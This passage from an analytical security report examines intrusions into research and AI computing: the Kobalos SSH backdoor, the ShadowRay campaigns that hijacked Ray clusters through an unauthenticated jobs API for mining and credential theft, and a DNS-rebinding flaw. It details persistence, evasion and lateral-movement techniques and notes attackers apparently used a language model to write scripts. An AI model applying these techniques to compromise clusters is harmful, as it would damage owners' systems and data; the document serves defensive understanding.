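Kobalos was a much more elaborate backdoor than .fonts. It let its operators read and write files and run any command. In some cases they had replaced the program that accepts SSH logins with a copy containing Kobalos. The copy survived restarts, and the backdoor opened only for connections from a particular source port, the number that identifies the caller's end of a connection. The caller also needed a secret key and a password. Any infected machine could relay connections to others or act as their control server, so an administrator might see traffic only from another victim, not from the operators' own address.

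On most of the infected machines that ESET investigated, the intruders had replaced the SSH program that researchers use to log in to other machines with a version that also recorded the username, password and destination. Kobalos's operators could change the dates on the files they replaced, according to MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attackers' techniques. Léveillé and Sanmillan think the stolen credentials may explain how Kobalos spread. If researchers from several universities used one infected machine, the intruders could collect logins for all of those universities.

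The doctored SSH programs that the KIT team found are weak evidence of a link to Kobalos, because the technique is common. An earlier ESET study had documented dozens of SSH backdoors.

ESET scanned the whole internet for machines that responded as Kobalos does, and estimated that there were tens of victims. Many were supercomputers or servers on academic networks, and one had 512 gigabytes of memory and almost a petabyte of storage. The others included a large internet provider in Asia and a North American company that sells security software. ESET notified the victims it identified.

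None of the machines infected with Kobalos seems to have been used for mining. ESET found no other malware on them except the credential stealer, and nothing in Kobalos's code indicated its purpose. ESET also could not capture its network traffic while the operators were using it, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Security researchers discover malware targeting supercomputers*. The researchers could not tell whether the operators wanted confidential information, money or something else.

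ESET did not tie Kobalos to the intrusions of May 2020. SecurityWeek reported that ESET's researchers had found no links to earlier incidents, which is slightly stronger than what the researchers wrote. Léveillé and Sanmillan count three campaigns against research computing between the end of 2019 and the middle of 2020: Kobalos, the mining campaign and the widespread one without a payload. The campaigns seemed to differ in tools, methods and skill, but they shared some of the network addresses from which the attacks came. After many months of investigation, it was still unclear whether the campaigns were connected or this was "a surprising coincidence". As with the computer in Kraków, shared addresses may mean only that different intruders used the same compromised machines.

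Kobalos shows that someone put a lot of work into getting access to research clusters without using them to mine. That makes it harder to assume that the intruders in the May incident were miners whom the administrators caught early.

### The criminal investigation

Bavaria's state criminal police and prosecutors' cybercrime office opened an investigation in 2020, partly to find out what the intruders had wanted. Five LRZ employees helped. When the interviewer told Kranzlmüller that the FBI blamed China, he replied that there was no evidence for this either and that LRZ would hold back on such suspicions. Davenport's slides from six years later identify no culprit and mention no prosecution.

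## ShadowRay: the first campaign against Ray clusters, 2023–2024

Ray clusters usually had no login, unlike the supercomputers that intruders entered with stolen logins in May 2020. In March 2024, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reported that attackers had taken over hundreds of these clusters by submitting jobs to them, much as the owners did, and had installed miners on many. Oligo, an Israeli company that sells security software, named the weakness ShadowRay, and the name now also refers to the attacks. The company called the attacks the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through flaws in AI infrastructure.

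### The flaw

Ray's head node runs the Dashboard, a web page where engineers monitor their jobs. The Jobs API accepts work through the same network port. A request to the API contains a command, which Ray ran on the cluster without checking who had sent it.

Bishop Fox, a security testing company, reported the problem to Anyscale in August 2023, according to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* (2023). Berenice Flores Garcia, who wrote Bishop Fox's advisory, told the outlet that an attacker needed only network access and some basic Python. A successful attacker could reach the operating system of every node. On Amazon's cloud, the attacker could also collect the sometimes highly privileged credentials that let programs on a rented machine use other cloud services.

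Bishop Fox published its advisory on 27 November 2023. The next day the missing check entered the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. It was one of five flaws in Ray that Bishop Fox, the security company Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex had found, some of them independently. Anyscale fixed the other four by version 2.8.1.

### The dispute

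In *Update on Ray CVEs*, published on 30 November 2023, Anyscale argued for leaving the fifth vulnerability unpatched because running whatever code a user sends is Ray's whole purpose. A vulnerability normally gives an attacker a power the designers meant to withhold. Anyone who can reach the Dashboard is already supposed to be able to run code, so in Anyscale's view the attacker gains nothing. Ray's documentation leaves protection to the surrounding network, and had warned that Ray would run a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's control of a machine) just as it would run a tuning experiment.

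Anyscale also worried that a login would offer "the facade of security", and that users might trust it too much and stop guarding the network. The concern has some merit, because Ray does not separate its users, so a single stolen credential would still give an attacker access to the whole cluster.

Oligo responded that many clusters were not on the closed networks that Anyscale had in mind, partly because of the usual ways of installing Ray. Engineers often start from templates, which are ready-made configuration files published on GitHub, the code-sharing site. According to Oligo, many of these templates left the Dashboard listening on every network connection the machine had and also forwarded outside traffic to it, which could expose it to the internet by default. Some also installed old versions of Ray that still had the four flaws Anyscale had fixed. Oligo also said that Ray's own guide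 to running it under Kubernetes encouraged people to expose the Dashboard. The industry experts its researchers asked about the Jobs API had not known it was there.

This reply is strong because a warning in the documentation does little good if the installation guide leads readers to do the opposite. Anyscale's paid, hosted version of Ray did have authentication, so the company evidently thought a login was worthwhile there. But Anyscale also controls the network around its hosted clusters, so it could still have sincerely feared that other users would rely on the login alone. False confidence seems the smaller danger, because anyone who accidentally exposed the Dashboard would have been much better off with a password on it.

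Anyscale conceded in the same post that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication in a later release, as one layer of defence among several. Oligo reports that the company considered the work complicated and likely to break existing programs. SecurityWeek later wrote that Ray's maintainers revisited their position only after Oligo's findings, which is a little unfair, since Anyscale had made its promise nearly four months earlier. But Anyscale took about two years to release the feature, which was off by default.

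### How the "disputed" label hid the flaw

When a software maker rejects a report, the catalogue can mark the entry "disputed". The label means only that the parties disagree, and the catalogue's operators do not rule on who is right. *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, still carried the label after Ray added optional authentication.

Most companies use scanners rather than read these entries individually. Scanners list installed software and look up each package and version in a database of known flaws. These databases copy data from one another, and several handled the label badly.

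Many tools rely on Google's Open Source Vulnerabilities database (OSV). Leitschuh (2025), in *Google's OSV Fix Just Added 500+ New Advisories*, explains that the program that converted catalogue entries for OSV treated "disputed" as "withdrawn". Its developers had wanted to avoid false alarms and had confused disputed entries with rejected ones. Oligo noticed in March 2024 that the Ray flaw was missing and asked why, but Google corrected the program only after Leitschuh raised the matter again in August 2025. The correction restored entries for more than 500 vulnerabilities in Ray and other software.

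GitHub's advisory database published an entry for the Ray flaw in November 2023, but the entry still listed no affected packages in October 2024, according to a copy in DKCERT's *ghsa-6wgj-66m2-xxp2* (2023). A scanner that looked up Ray by name would have found no match. GitHub's staff reviewed the entry on 30 September 2025, according to OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), which now lists every release up to 2.49.2 as affected. The official description names only 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the versions in Bishop Fox's advisory, so an engineer who took it literally could have upgraded to 2.9 and believed the problem was solved.

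Some suppliers adopted Anyscale's view. Chainguard's notice *CGA-6v3r-ch3m-465f* lists a package of vLLM, a program for running language models, as "Not affected" on the ground that the vulnerable code is not present. The only explanation it gives is Anyscale's statement that Ray belongs on controlled networks, which has no bearing on whether the code is there. The practice continued after the correction at Google. In May 2026 another supplier, Echo, withdrew its own notice, and the summary in OSV's *ECHO-de8f-2ad3-e61d* (2026) begins "Disputed by Anyscale".

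As of October 2025, the Ray flaw was also missing from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)'s list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, which many organisations use to decide what to fix first. The label does not explain this omission. Leitschuh attributes it to CISA's rule that an entry must come with a clear action for the affected organisation, and Anyscale had issued no patch. The security company VulnCheck, whose own list has no such rule, had added the flaw in August 2024.

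Dark Reading had covered the flaw in November 2023, and *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in the Anyscale Ray AI Framework*, a notice from the IT department of the University of California, San Francisco, passed on Bishop Fox's warning. Oligo therefore goes too far in writing that security teams around the world "had no idea that they could be at risk". Better vulnerability databases would also have helped less than one might expect. A scanner that checks only package versions cannot detect whether a Dashboard is open to the internet, so it would have flagged every Ray installation, including the well-guarded ones, and no newer version was available to clear the alert. Still, an alert might have led some engineers to check their firewall.

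### What Oligo found on the clusters

Most of the clusters that Oligo identified and reported already had miners or reverse shells on them. In a reverse shell, the hijacked machine opens a connection to the attacker's computer, and the attacker types commands through it. This gets past many firewalls because they block incoming connections from unknown computers but allow outgoing ones.

The attackers tested which clusters would run their code by submitting a small job, lightly encoded to disguise its contents. The job made the machine look up a domain name belonging to Interactsh, a free service that legitimate security testers also use. The lookup confirmed that the job had run and revealed the machine's address, without involving a server of the attackers' own that a defender might have recognised.

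The attackers used several miners, including XMRig, which is best known for mining Monero. Some copies of XMRig ran only in memory, leaving no file on disk for a virus scanner to find. The attackers also used NBMiner, which mines on GPUs, and Java programs that mined Zephyr, a lesser-known relative of Monero. Oligo saw patterns across the clusters that suggested the same people were behind many of the break-ins. It thought they probably belonged to an established group but did not name one.

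The victims included medical and video analytics companies and what Oligo calls elite educational institutions. Oligo also lists biopharma and cryptocurrency among the affected sectors.

The 2020 intruders had to exploit a flaw in the operating system to become root. Attackers on Ray often did not need to, because many of the clusters already ran with root privileges. In one case the attackers tried to gain root access through sudo, a standard Linux program for running commands as an administrator, but the machine did not have it. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in its catalogue of attacks, records the attempt but does not mention that it failed.

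An AI cluster also gives an intruder a good deal more than processors. Engineers connect it to whatever their programs need and often leave the passwords where those programs can read them. Oligo found:

- the AI workloads themselves, which an intruder could use to steal a model or to tamper with one during training
- passwords for production databases, with which an intruder could quietly copy the data and, on some machines, alter it or encrypt it for ransom
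- private SSH keys, which might open other machines built from the same template
- access to accounts with cloud providers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and to Kubernetes, through which an intruder could reach a company's other programs
- tokens, which are strings that work like passwords, for OpenAI's models, the payment company Stripe and the messaging service Slack
- tokens for Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, some of which allowed the holder to replace a company's published models with altered ones

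Many machines also kept a history of past commands, which could contain more secrets and would have shown an intruder what the machine was used for.

It is less clear how much of this the attackers took. Oligo found in the clusters' job histories that someone had read the file of password hashes several times, and it treats this as theft. For most of the other items, its report shows that the credentials were within reach but gives no instance of anyone using them. Oligo submitted the OpenAI tokens through OpenAI's programme for reporting security problems. The Record's *Thousands of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say* made the stronger claim that hackers had leaked a trove of sensitive information. The miners are the best evidence of what the attackers wanted, but the attackers may also have sold stolen credentials.

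### Hundreds of clusters, thousands of servers

Oligo's figures are hard to compare because its report switches between counting companies, servers and clusters. Oligo says in the title and introduction that attackers had compromised thousands of exposed Ray servers. It also says in the introduction that thousands of companies and servers were exposed to the attack, but a few paragraphs later it puts the number of exposed companies in the hundreds. When discussing money, it refers to "hundreds of compromised clusters", each with many nodes.

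The figures of hundreds of clusters and thousands of servers are compatible. TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack* reports that a team at Oligo had observed around 500 exposed internet addresses, which the team said "could equate to hundreds of organizations". If each address was the head of a cluster and attackers had taken all of them, a modest average of four machines per cluster would make 2,000 servers. But Oligo did not say how many of the exposed addresses were compromised. If 300 were, the average would have to be nearly seven to reach the same total.

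The figure of thousands of companies is much harder to justify, and nothing else in Oligo's account supports it, but The Record put it in its headline. SecurityWeek's *Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Hundreds of Clusters* uses the safer figure.

Anyscale told TechTarget that, to its knowledge, no customer had reported malicious activity connected with the flaw. This is consistent with Oligo's findings, because Anyscale's hosted clusters had authentication and organisations can download the free software without ever dealing with Anyscale.

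### The seven months

Oligo writes that attackers had been exploiting the flaw for seven months. The earliest miner it could date was installed on 21 February 2024, less than five weeks before its report appeared on 26 March.

The longer period depends on one internet address. Using public records of internet scans, Oligo found that the address had been accepting connections on the relevant port since 5 September 2023. Oligo at first concluded only that the breach "might have started before the vulnerability was disclosed". Elsewhere in the report, it dates the first evidence of an attack to 5 September and states that the attackers had "at least 7 months" to use the hardware. Even counted from that date, the period is 203 days, slightly less than seven months.

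An open port shows that a machine was reachable. If the address belonged to a victim, its owner may have exposed the Dashboard to the internet in September and had no intruder until February. If it belonged to the attackers, they had a server running by September but may have been using it for something else.

The attacks could still have started early, since an attacker could have learned about Ray's lack of access control from its documentation without waiting for Bishop Fox. But Oligo told TechTarget that it did not consider ShadowRay a zero-day, which is odd if attackers were using the flaw twelve weeks before anyone published it.

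Later accounts repeated the seven-month figure without the reservation. The Record reported that some machines had been compromised for at least that long. MITRE says the campaign was first seen in September 2023, but its only source is Oligo, so its entry adds no confirmation. Oligo directly documented about five weeks of mining.

### Almost a billion dollars

The most quoted number in Oligo's report is an estimate that the machines and computing power that might have been compromised were worth "almost a billion USD". Oligo gives no calculation, but it does say that renting a GPU machine from Amazon could cost as much as $858,480 a year at the on-demand rate, which customers pay when they rent by the hour without a commitment.

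The most expensive machine rents for $858,480 a year, or $98 an hour. The billion-dollar estimate is equivalent to renting about 1,165 of these machines for a full year. Spread over 500 clusters, that would be two or three machines per cluster, which is believable.

The $98 hourly price and the one-year period are less believable. The one GPU model that Oligo names from a compromised machine is the A6000, a professional workstation card, and a machine with a few of these rents for far less than $98 an hour. There is also no evidence that the attackers held any machine for a year. At $98 an hour, one machine costs about $477,000 over 203 days, so reaching a billion dollars would take nearly 2,100 machines. Over the 34 days between the first dated miner and the report, it would take about 12,500. A billion dollars is therefore closer to an upper limit on what the hardware could have cost than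 to an estimate of what the attackers used.

The figure also does not measure what the victims lost. Many were paying for their machines anyway, and the miners would have slowed their jobs, used some electricity or increased their cloud bills.

The rental value of the machines is a poor guide to what the attackers earned, because a miner's income depends on the coins it wins, and their price bears no fixed relation to the machine's rent. The only evidence of the attackers' earnings comes from a pool that mines the cryptocurrency Zephyr. Oligo found one of their accounts with the pool in the commands that had started the miners. The account ranked 148th of 3,216 on the pool's public leaderboard, in the top 5 per cent.

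The attackers' rank in the pool doesn't measure how much they earned. Many members of mining pools are hobbyists with a single computer, and a few dozen hijacked servers might be enough to outrank nearly all of them. Zephyr, like Monero, is mined mainly on ordinary processors, so the rank may reflect very little of what the attackers did with the GPUs. They also ran XMRig and NBMiner, so they may have had other accounts in other pools. Oligo reports no earnings for any of these accounts.

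### Independent evidence

Oligo had a commercial interest in its findings. It sells software that monitors running programs, and it argues in its report that scanners cannot detect attacks like this one and that companies should monitor running systems instead. The page ends with an invitation to book a briefing. This doesn't make the findings false, and Oligo published technical traces of the attacks that others could look for on their own machines. But it is a reason to check whether anyone else observed the attacks.

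Censys, a company that scans the whole internet, looked for exposed Ray Dashboards within two days. Its *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) confirms that Ray Dashboards were open to the public, though a scan from outside could not determine their versions. This supports Oligo's claim that clusters were exposed, but does not show how many were broken into.

CISA assessed the flaw on 29 March, three days after Oligo's report. It concluded that attackers could automate an attack and gain total control, according to the copy in CIRCL's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023). But it listed exploitation only as "poc" (proof of concept), the category for flaws with a published demonstration and no reliable evidence of real attacks. CISA may have been unpersuaded or may not have caught up. The record still carried the same assessment in December 2025, by which time several groups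 were attacking Ray, so the assessment is a poor guide to whether attacks were taking place.

The closest thing to separate confirmation came from TXOne Networks, another security vendor. Toyama (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Under Siege*, reports that the company's sensors picked up the first attempts to exploit the flaw in April and May 2024. The few attempts detected mostly tried to open a reverse shell, as Oligo's attackers had done. They are weaker evidence for Oligo's account because they came after its report and may have been inspired by it. But the lack of detections before April doesn't show that there were no earlier attacks, since attackers who choose their targets from a list of known Ray Dashboards could easily miss one company's sensors.

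Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, published the day after Oligo's report, did not dispute the attacks. It cited evidence, which it attributed to Oligo, of "malicious exploitation of some misconfigured Ray open source clusters". By calling the clusters "misconfigured", Anyscale kept the responsibility with users. Taken together, the evidence makes it very likely that attackers were mining on open Ray clusters in early 2024, but the only source for the number of clusters is Oligo's own claim.

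Along with its reply, Anyscale released a tool for checking whether a cluster was exposed. A user ran a script on the cluster that listed the ports Ray was using, and an Anyscale server tried to connect to them from outside. If a connection succeeded, the user received a warning. The tool did not control access, although TechTarget described it as an authentication tool. Anyscale acknowledged that a program other than Ray could be using an open port, and that a firewall that redirected traffic between ports could make an exposed cluster look safe. The company planned to build the check into Ray 2.11, due that April.

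## ShadowRay 2.0: a self-spreading campaign, 2024–2025

Anyscale's checker could warn only the people who ran it, and many Ray clusters stayed open to the internet. In autumn 2025, researchers at Oligo noticed that some of Oligo's customers were using Ray, looked into the unpatched flaw again, and found new attackers exploiting it. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), which Oligo published on 18 November, describes a group using the name IronErn440. Like the first attackers, the group mined cryptocurrency on the clusters it broke into. It also used them to search for new victims.

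Lumelsky and Elbaz think the operation could have begun in September 2024, but they don't explain why they chose that date. SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* reported without qualification that the campaign had been active since then. Oligo gives precise dates only for activity in November 2025.

### How the attackers moved from cluster to cluster

To find clusters that would run their code, the attackers first sent Ray Dashboards across the internet a test job that made any machine running it contact Interactsh. The earlier attackers had used the same kind of job. The new attackers could then ignore every server that made no contact.

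They then submitted longer scripts through the Jobs API. Some scripts checked whether the machine was rented from Amazon or had at least four processors. The attackers later raised that minimum to eight. One script labelled any machine with eight processors and root access a "VERY GOOD BOY". When a script failed, Ray recorded the error in the job's log, which the attackers could read through the same open Dashboard. Lumelsky and Elbaz saw scripts fail for lack of permissions, then saw corrected versions succeed.

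The attackers used Ray's own scheduler to reach the rest of the cluster. Ray normally decides where a task runs, but a program can also assign it to a particular node. The attackers' script listed every working node and submitted one copy of the job to each. The Hacker News (2025) notes that this let them reach nodes that were not exposed to the internet. They could therefore take over the whole cluster even if its owner had exposed only the head node, without exploiting another flaw or stealing a key.

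The attackers also made their software hard to remove. On each machine they set up a scheduled task that fetched a script every 15 minutes from a public repository on GitLab, a code-sharing site similar to GitHub, and ran it. If an administrator deleted the miner but missed the scheduled task, the miner might have returned within 15 minutes. The attackers could also change the software on all their victims' machines by editing one file. They gave themselves another way in by adding their own SSH key to the list that root accepts, a method that intruders had used in 2004. GitHub hosted some of the mining software, so machines in China received a separate version of the script that fetched files through a relay in case the local network blocked GitHub.

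Several groups competed for the same clusters. To remove rival miners, IronErn440's scripts killed processes that had a known miner's name or used more than a quarter of a processor, sparing the group's own. They also blocked connections to rival mining pools and changed firewall rules to keep other attackers from getting back in. A researcher's training job can easily use more than a quarter of a processor too, and Lumelsky and Elbaz report that attackers often killed legitimate work. This risked exposing attackers who were trying to stay hidden, since a researcher is more likely to investigate a job that dies than one that runs a little slowly.

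Finally, the hijacked clusters sent test jobs to other Ray Dashboards around the world. This spread the search over many unrelated addresses, so defenders could not stop it by blocking one of them. Lumelsky and Elbaz call the result a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. In their outline, however, the new victim's callback goes to the attackers, who then send the full script. The attackers may well have automated that step, but the outline does not show the clusters infecting one another without outside help. Lumelsky and Elbaz also describe the growth as exponential but give no count of hijacked clusters over time.

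### The takedowns of 5 and 17 November

Oligo reported the repository to GitLab, which removed it and the attackers' account on 5 November. Five days later, the attackers had a new repository on GitHub. Oligo found it through a compromised cluster whose script fetched files from there. Oligo reported the new account, and GitHub blocked it on 17 November, but the attackers opened another within two hours.

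A GitHub spokesperson confirmed to CyberScoop that the company had removed accounts that broke its rules on malware (*Hackers turn open-source AI framework into global cryptojacking operation*). The campaign was still running when Oligo published its report. The attackers had probably lost an account before, because one of their scripts contained the name of an older GitLab account, which was also blocked.

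Removing a repository stopped the scheduled tasks from fetching updates but left installed miners in place. The attackers could also reach their victims through SSH keys they had left behind and, on some machines, through reverse shells, one of which stayed open for 22 hours. If the owner had not closed the Dashboard, the attackers could submit another job.

Lumelsky and Elbaz believe the campaign was automated, partly because it recovered so fast. That is possible, but a person with a copy of the files could open an account and upload them in much less than two hours. The attackers needed five days after the first takedown, which suggests they had no replacement ready, but by the second they had learned to expect takedowns.

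### How the miners stayed hidden

One of the attackers' scripts counted a cluster's processors and GPUs and requested 60% of them for mining. The owner's programs could keep running on the rest, so nobody would see the cluster at full load without explanation. *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* (Underhill, 2025) reports that the miners typically used about 60% of the available capacity.

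But Oligo found several compromised clusters running at 99% of their processor capacity, and another where many nodes were at 100%. This may be because Ray uses such requests to decide where to place a task, but does not stop the task from using more than it requested. The script also calculated its 60% for the cluster as a whole, so it could have filled some nodes completely and left others alone. Lumelsky and Elbaz describe the largest cluster this way, with 60% of it at full load. Or a rival group with no interest in hiding may have taken over the busiest machines.

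The attackers gave their programs innocent names. One posed as a kernel worker, a kind of background process common on any Linux machine. Others were named to look like a filter for internet addresses or a copy of Python, the language in which most Ray programs are written. These names would get past an administrator who glanced at a list of processes, though a kernel worker that keeps a processor fully busy for days should look odd. The miners' connections to the pool were encrypted and used the same port as secure websites, so they resembled ordinary web traffic.

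In the second wave, the attackers added a custom program that unpacked their software in memory. This program made requests directly to the operating system, bypassing the standard library that many security products monitor. When the researchers checked the miner on VirusTotal, 28 of 65 antivirus products flagged it.

The most striking example of concealment involves GPUs, but the evidence is ambiguous. On one compromised machine, Ray's Dashboard showed 0% GPU use while 23.9 GB of GPU memory was occupied. Lumelsky and Elbaz conclude that a miner was using the GPU through a separate process that the Dashboard didn't track. They may be right, but a language model that is loaded but idle produces the same readings, because it occupies GPU memory without running any calculations. The GPU's power consumption, or a list of the programs using it, would distinguish the two.

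There is better evidence that the attackers wanted GPUs. They looked for clusters with Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU designed for AI work. In the second wave, their script checked for an Nvidia GPU and, if it found one, installed Rigel, a GPU miner. They also had an account with a mining pool for Zano, a cryptocurrency mined on GPUs.

### Code written with a language model

Lumelsky and Elbaz think that a language model wrote some of the attackers' scripts. The scripts contained docstrings, which explain code to other programmers. They also printed messages that served no purpose and handled errors with unusual care. Language models write this way by default, but people writing malware for their own use seldom do. One comment read "Suppress the warnings inside payload as well", as if the model were repeating a request. The scripts of the second wave had notes in capital letters and a long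 record of changes. The attackers deleted all the comments from one script in a single edit, perhaps with a model's help.

This evidence is stylistic, and a tidy programmer could leave most of the same traces, though the comment about warnings is harder to explain without a model. By late 2025, using a model to write short scripts was so common that it would be more surprising if the attackers had not used one.

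It is less clear how much the model helped. The attackers first broke in with demonstration code that others had published, and the rest of their scripts mostly combined familiar techniques. A model would have saved them time, especially in fixing errors. The program that unpacked software in memory took more skill, and Lumelsky and Elbaz do not attribute it to a model.

### The 230,000 exposed servers

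The most repeated number in Oligo's report is 230,000, which is how many Ray servers Lumelsky and Elbaz say were exposed to the internet. They write that only "a portion" were confirmed as vulnerable or already compromised, and they don't say how many the attackers took over.

CyberScoop distinguished exposed servers from compromised ones, but others did not. *ShadowRay Strikes Back*, an advisory from the security company Hive Pro, describes a campaign "to compromise over 200,000 exposed Ray servers globally". SecurityWeek made a subtler mistake when it reported that many servers belonging to startups and research labs had been compromised. Lumelsky and Elbaz had written only that many of the exposed servers belonged to such organizations.

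The number is doubtful even as a count of exposed servers. Lumelsky and Elbaz give 230,000 in their introduction and 200,000 further on, and acknowledge that some were honeypots, decoys that imitate vulnerable machines to attract and record attacks. They write that they saw only a few thousand exposed servers during the first campaign, but a caption gives the increase as tenfold, which would mean about 20,000. Both of these earlier figures are far above the 315 hosts with exposed Ray Dashboards that Censys found in March 2024.

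The 2025 figure comes from Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet, and decoys can greatly inflate its counts. In *There Are Too Many Damn Honeypots*, Baines examined a similar count for Confluence, a program that companies use for internal documents. A common Shodan search returned about 241,000 servers. Baines filtered out decoys by looking for details they got wrong, such as giving every visitor the same session number, and about 4,200 servers remained. Some decoys contained the identifying marks of several unrelated products, apparently so that attackers who choose targets through Shodan would find them when searching for any of those products.

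Shodan's labels for vulnerable machines can also be wrong when no decoys are involved. In *Trust but Verify*, Huang, Griffioen and colleagues (2025) tested machines that Shodan had labelled as having any of 20 flaws, based on the software version they reported. The researchers sent each machine a harmless request to check whether it had the flaw, and found that more than 95% of the labels were false alarms. Neither study examined Ray, so neither gives a factor by which to reduce Oligo's figure, but both are good reasons to treat it with caution.

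The only other count close to Oligo's comes from a pseudonymous researcher, hacker_might, who reported more than 184,000 Ray Dashboards open without a login. This is a weak source. The researcher announced the finding on a forum, where a reader complained that the article seemed to be written by AI. The researcher agreed but said that the research was original.

Other counts are much lower, although they measure somewhat different things:

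- Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, used a Chinese search engine called FOFA to look for 15 kinds of AI software in April 2025. They found 320,102 services, of which only 365 were Ray Serve, the part of Ray that answers requests to a model. An exposed Dashboard without Ray Serve would not appear in this count.
- Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-48198 · Anyscale · Ray* (2025), an entry in a database of vulnerabilities, gives about 2,100 Ray installations vulnerable to a later flaw, through which a malicious website could attack a developer's machine. It does not explain how anyone counted them. Every version before 2.52.0 had this flaw, so a full count in November 2025 should have included nearly every Ray server on the internet.
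- Censys found 183,000 addresses associated with AI services of all kinds in October 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). If Censys included Ray among them, there cannot have been 230,000 real Ray servers a month later, unless the number rose extraordinarily fast.

These counts fit a true figure in the thousands better than one in the hundreds of thousands, but they differ too much to support a precise estimate. Even a few thousand clusters would be plenty for a miner, because a single cluster can contain many machines.

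### The thousand-node cluster

In the second wave, the attackers compromised a cluster with more than a thousand active nodes, the largest victim in Oligo's report. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that it would cost more than $3 million a year to rent at on-demand prices, and elsewhere put its value at $4 million.

The cluster's price suggests that it did not contain much AI hardware. A thousand nodes running all year come to 8.76 million node-hours. At $4 million, each node-hour costs about $0.46, and at $3 million about $0.34. The cluster had more than a thousand nodes, so the true averages would be lower. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of renting a single A100 at $3 to $4 an hour, so the average node cost less than a sixth as much per hour as one such GPU.

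The cluster could still have contained some A100s. At $3 an hour each, the whole $4 million would have paid for about 150, leaving nothing for the other 850 or more nodes. The price does not rule out older GPUs, which are cheaper. But most of the nodes probably had ordinary processors and no GPU, which is consistent with Lumelsky and Elbaz describing the cluster's load in terms of its processors.

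The lack of GPUs hardly mattered for mining Monero, but it would have made the cluster much less useful for training or running a large AI model than its size and price suggest.

The attackers ran 60% of the cluster at full load, using capacity that would have cost at most about $6,600 a day to rent. Oligo does not report how much they earned, but Lumelsky and Elbaz saw that the attackers' pools were making regular payments. In the second wave, the attackers rose to first place in one pool, but it had only a little over 100 registered miners, so their rank is almost as poor a guide to their income as the first campaign's rank in its Zephyr pool.

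### Exposed data and attacks on other targets

One compromised server was connected to a shared drive that held a 240 GB archive of a company's source code, AI models and data sets. According to Lumelsky and Elbaz, the archive contained everything the company had worked on for the past few years. They also write that it would expand to petabytes, which is hard to believe. Even one petabyte is more than 4,000 times the archive's size, and AI models and most large data sets compress far less than that.

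The attackers could access the archive, but Oligo's report does not show that they copied it. The incident database of Wiz, a cloud security company, lists source code, models and data sets as stolen in the campaign, but Lumelsky and Elbaz write only that attackers "could steal them". They do state that the attackers took login details for a MySQL database, which gave full control of the data behind a live application. For a company whose main asset is a model, an archive like this could be worth far more than the processor time the miners used.

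The attackers also used the hijacked machines to attack other computers. They installed sockstress, a denial-of-service tool that tries to make a server unavailable by opening many connections and keeping them open until the server runs out of memory to track them. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the targets were production websites, but the attackers chose a port that mining pools commonly use, so the targets may have been rival pools. That would fit the group's efforts to remove rival miners. The attackers may also have been renting out this attack capacity, though Oligo gives no example of a customer.

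Other attackers soon began exploiting the Ray flaw. Toyama reports that TXOne's sensors, which had detected only a few attempts in 2024, recorded 803 in the last three months of 2025: 45 in October, 386 in November and 372 in December. Toyama attributes the first of these to ShadowRay and later ones to the operators of three established botnets (networks of hijacked machines under common control). RondoDox began using the flaw in late November, and MooBot and KmsdBot followed in late December. MooBot's operators mainly use hijacked machines for denial-of-service attacks, and KmsdBot's also use them to mine cryptocurrency. All three started after Oligo published its report, which may have drawn some of them to Ray. Toyama does not say how many clusters the botnets took over.

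## Attacks on Ray clusters in 2026

Until late 2025, the known attacks on Ray began at clusters left open to the internet. In November 2025, Ray's developers disclosed a flaw that let a malicious web page run code on a Ray instance outsiders could not connect to, as long as someone with access to that instance opened the page. CISA listed the flaw as actively exploited on 17 August 2026. That October, Elastic Security Labs saw attackers enter a machine through an exposed Ray interface, start mining, and falsify the readings that would have shown its GPUs were in use.

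### How a web page could reach a private Ray instance

The flaw, CVE-2025-62593, mainly affected developers who ran Ray on their own computers while writing and testing programs. Ray can be set to accept connections only from programs on the same computer. But the developer's browser is one of those programs, and it runs code written by strangers, which most web pages contain.

Browsers let a program on a web page exchange data freely only with the website it came from, which they identify mainly by its name. Attackers can get around this rule with a method called DNS rebinding. DNS is the internet's directory, which translates a website's name into the numerical address of a machine. When a developer opens the attacker's page, the browser looks up the name and loads the page from the attacker's server. The attacker then changes the directory entry so that the same name points to the developer's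 own computer. Because the name is still the same, the browser allows the program's next request to its website and delivers it to Ray.

Ray tried to block requests from web pages by checking the User-Agent, a line in every web request that identifies the program that sent it. Nearly all browsers begin this line with "Mozilla", so Ray refused requests that did. However, the standard for such requests lets a web page's code change the line, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-62593 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. When a page did this, Ray treated the request as coming from an ordinary program and ran the command it contained. According to the entry, the attack worked through Firefox and Safari and could be delivered by a malicious advertisement, so developers who avoided suspicious websites were not necessarily safe.

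A private network blocks connections from outside, but this connection came from the browser of someone entitled to use Ray. Corgea, a software security company, calls the browser a "confused deputy", a program with legitimate access that an outsider tricks into using that access for them.

The attack could also reach Ray on other machines in a private network, according to Hexnode, which sells device-management software. That would usually be harder, because the attacker would have to know or guess the private address of a company's cluster, whereas the address a computer uses for itself is the same everywhere. The most likely victim was therefore a developer's workstation. Mining on it would earn very little, but its passwords and keys could be worth much more, since developers often have access to their employer's code, cloud accounts and larger clusters.

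### Nine months from the fix to CISA's list

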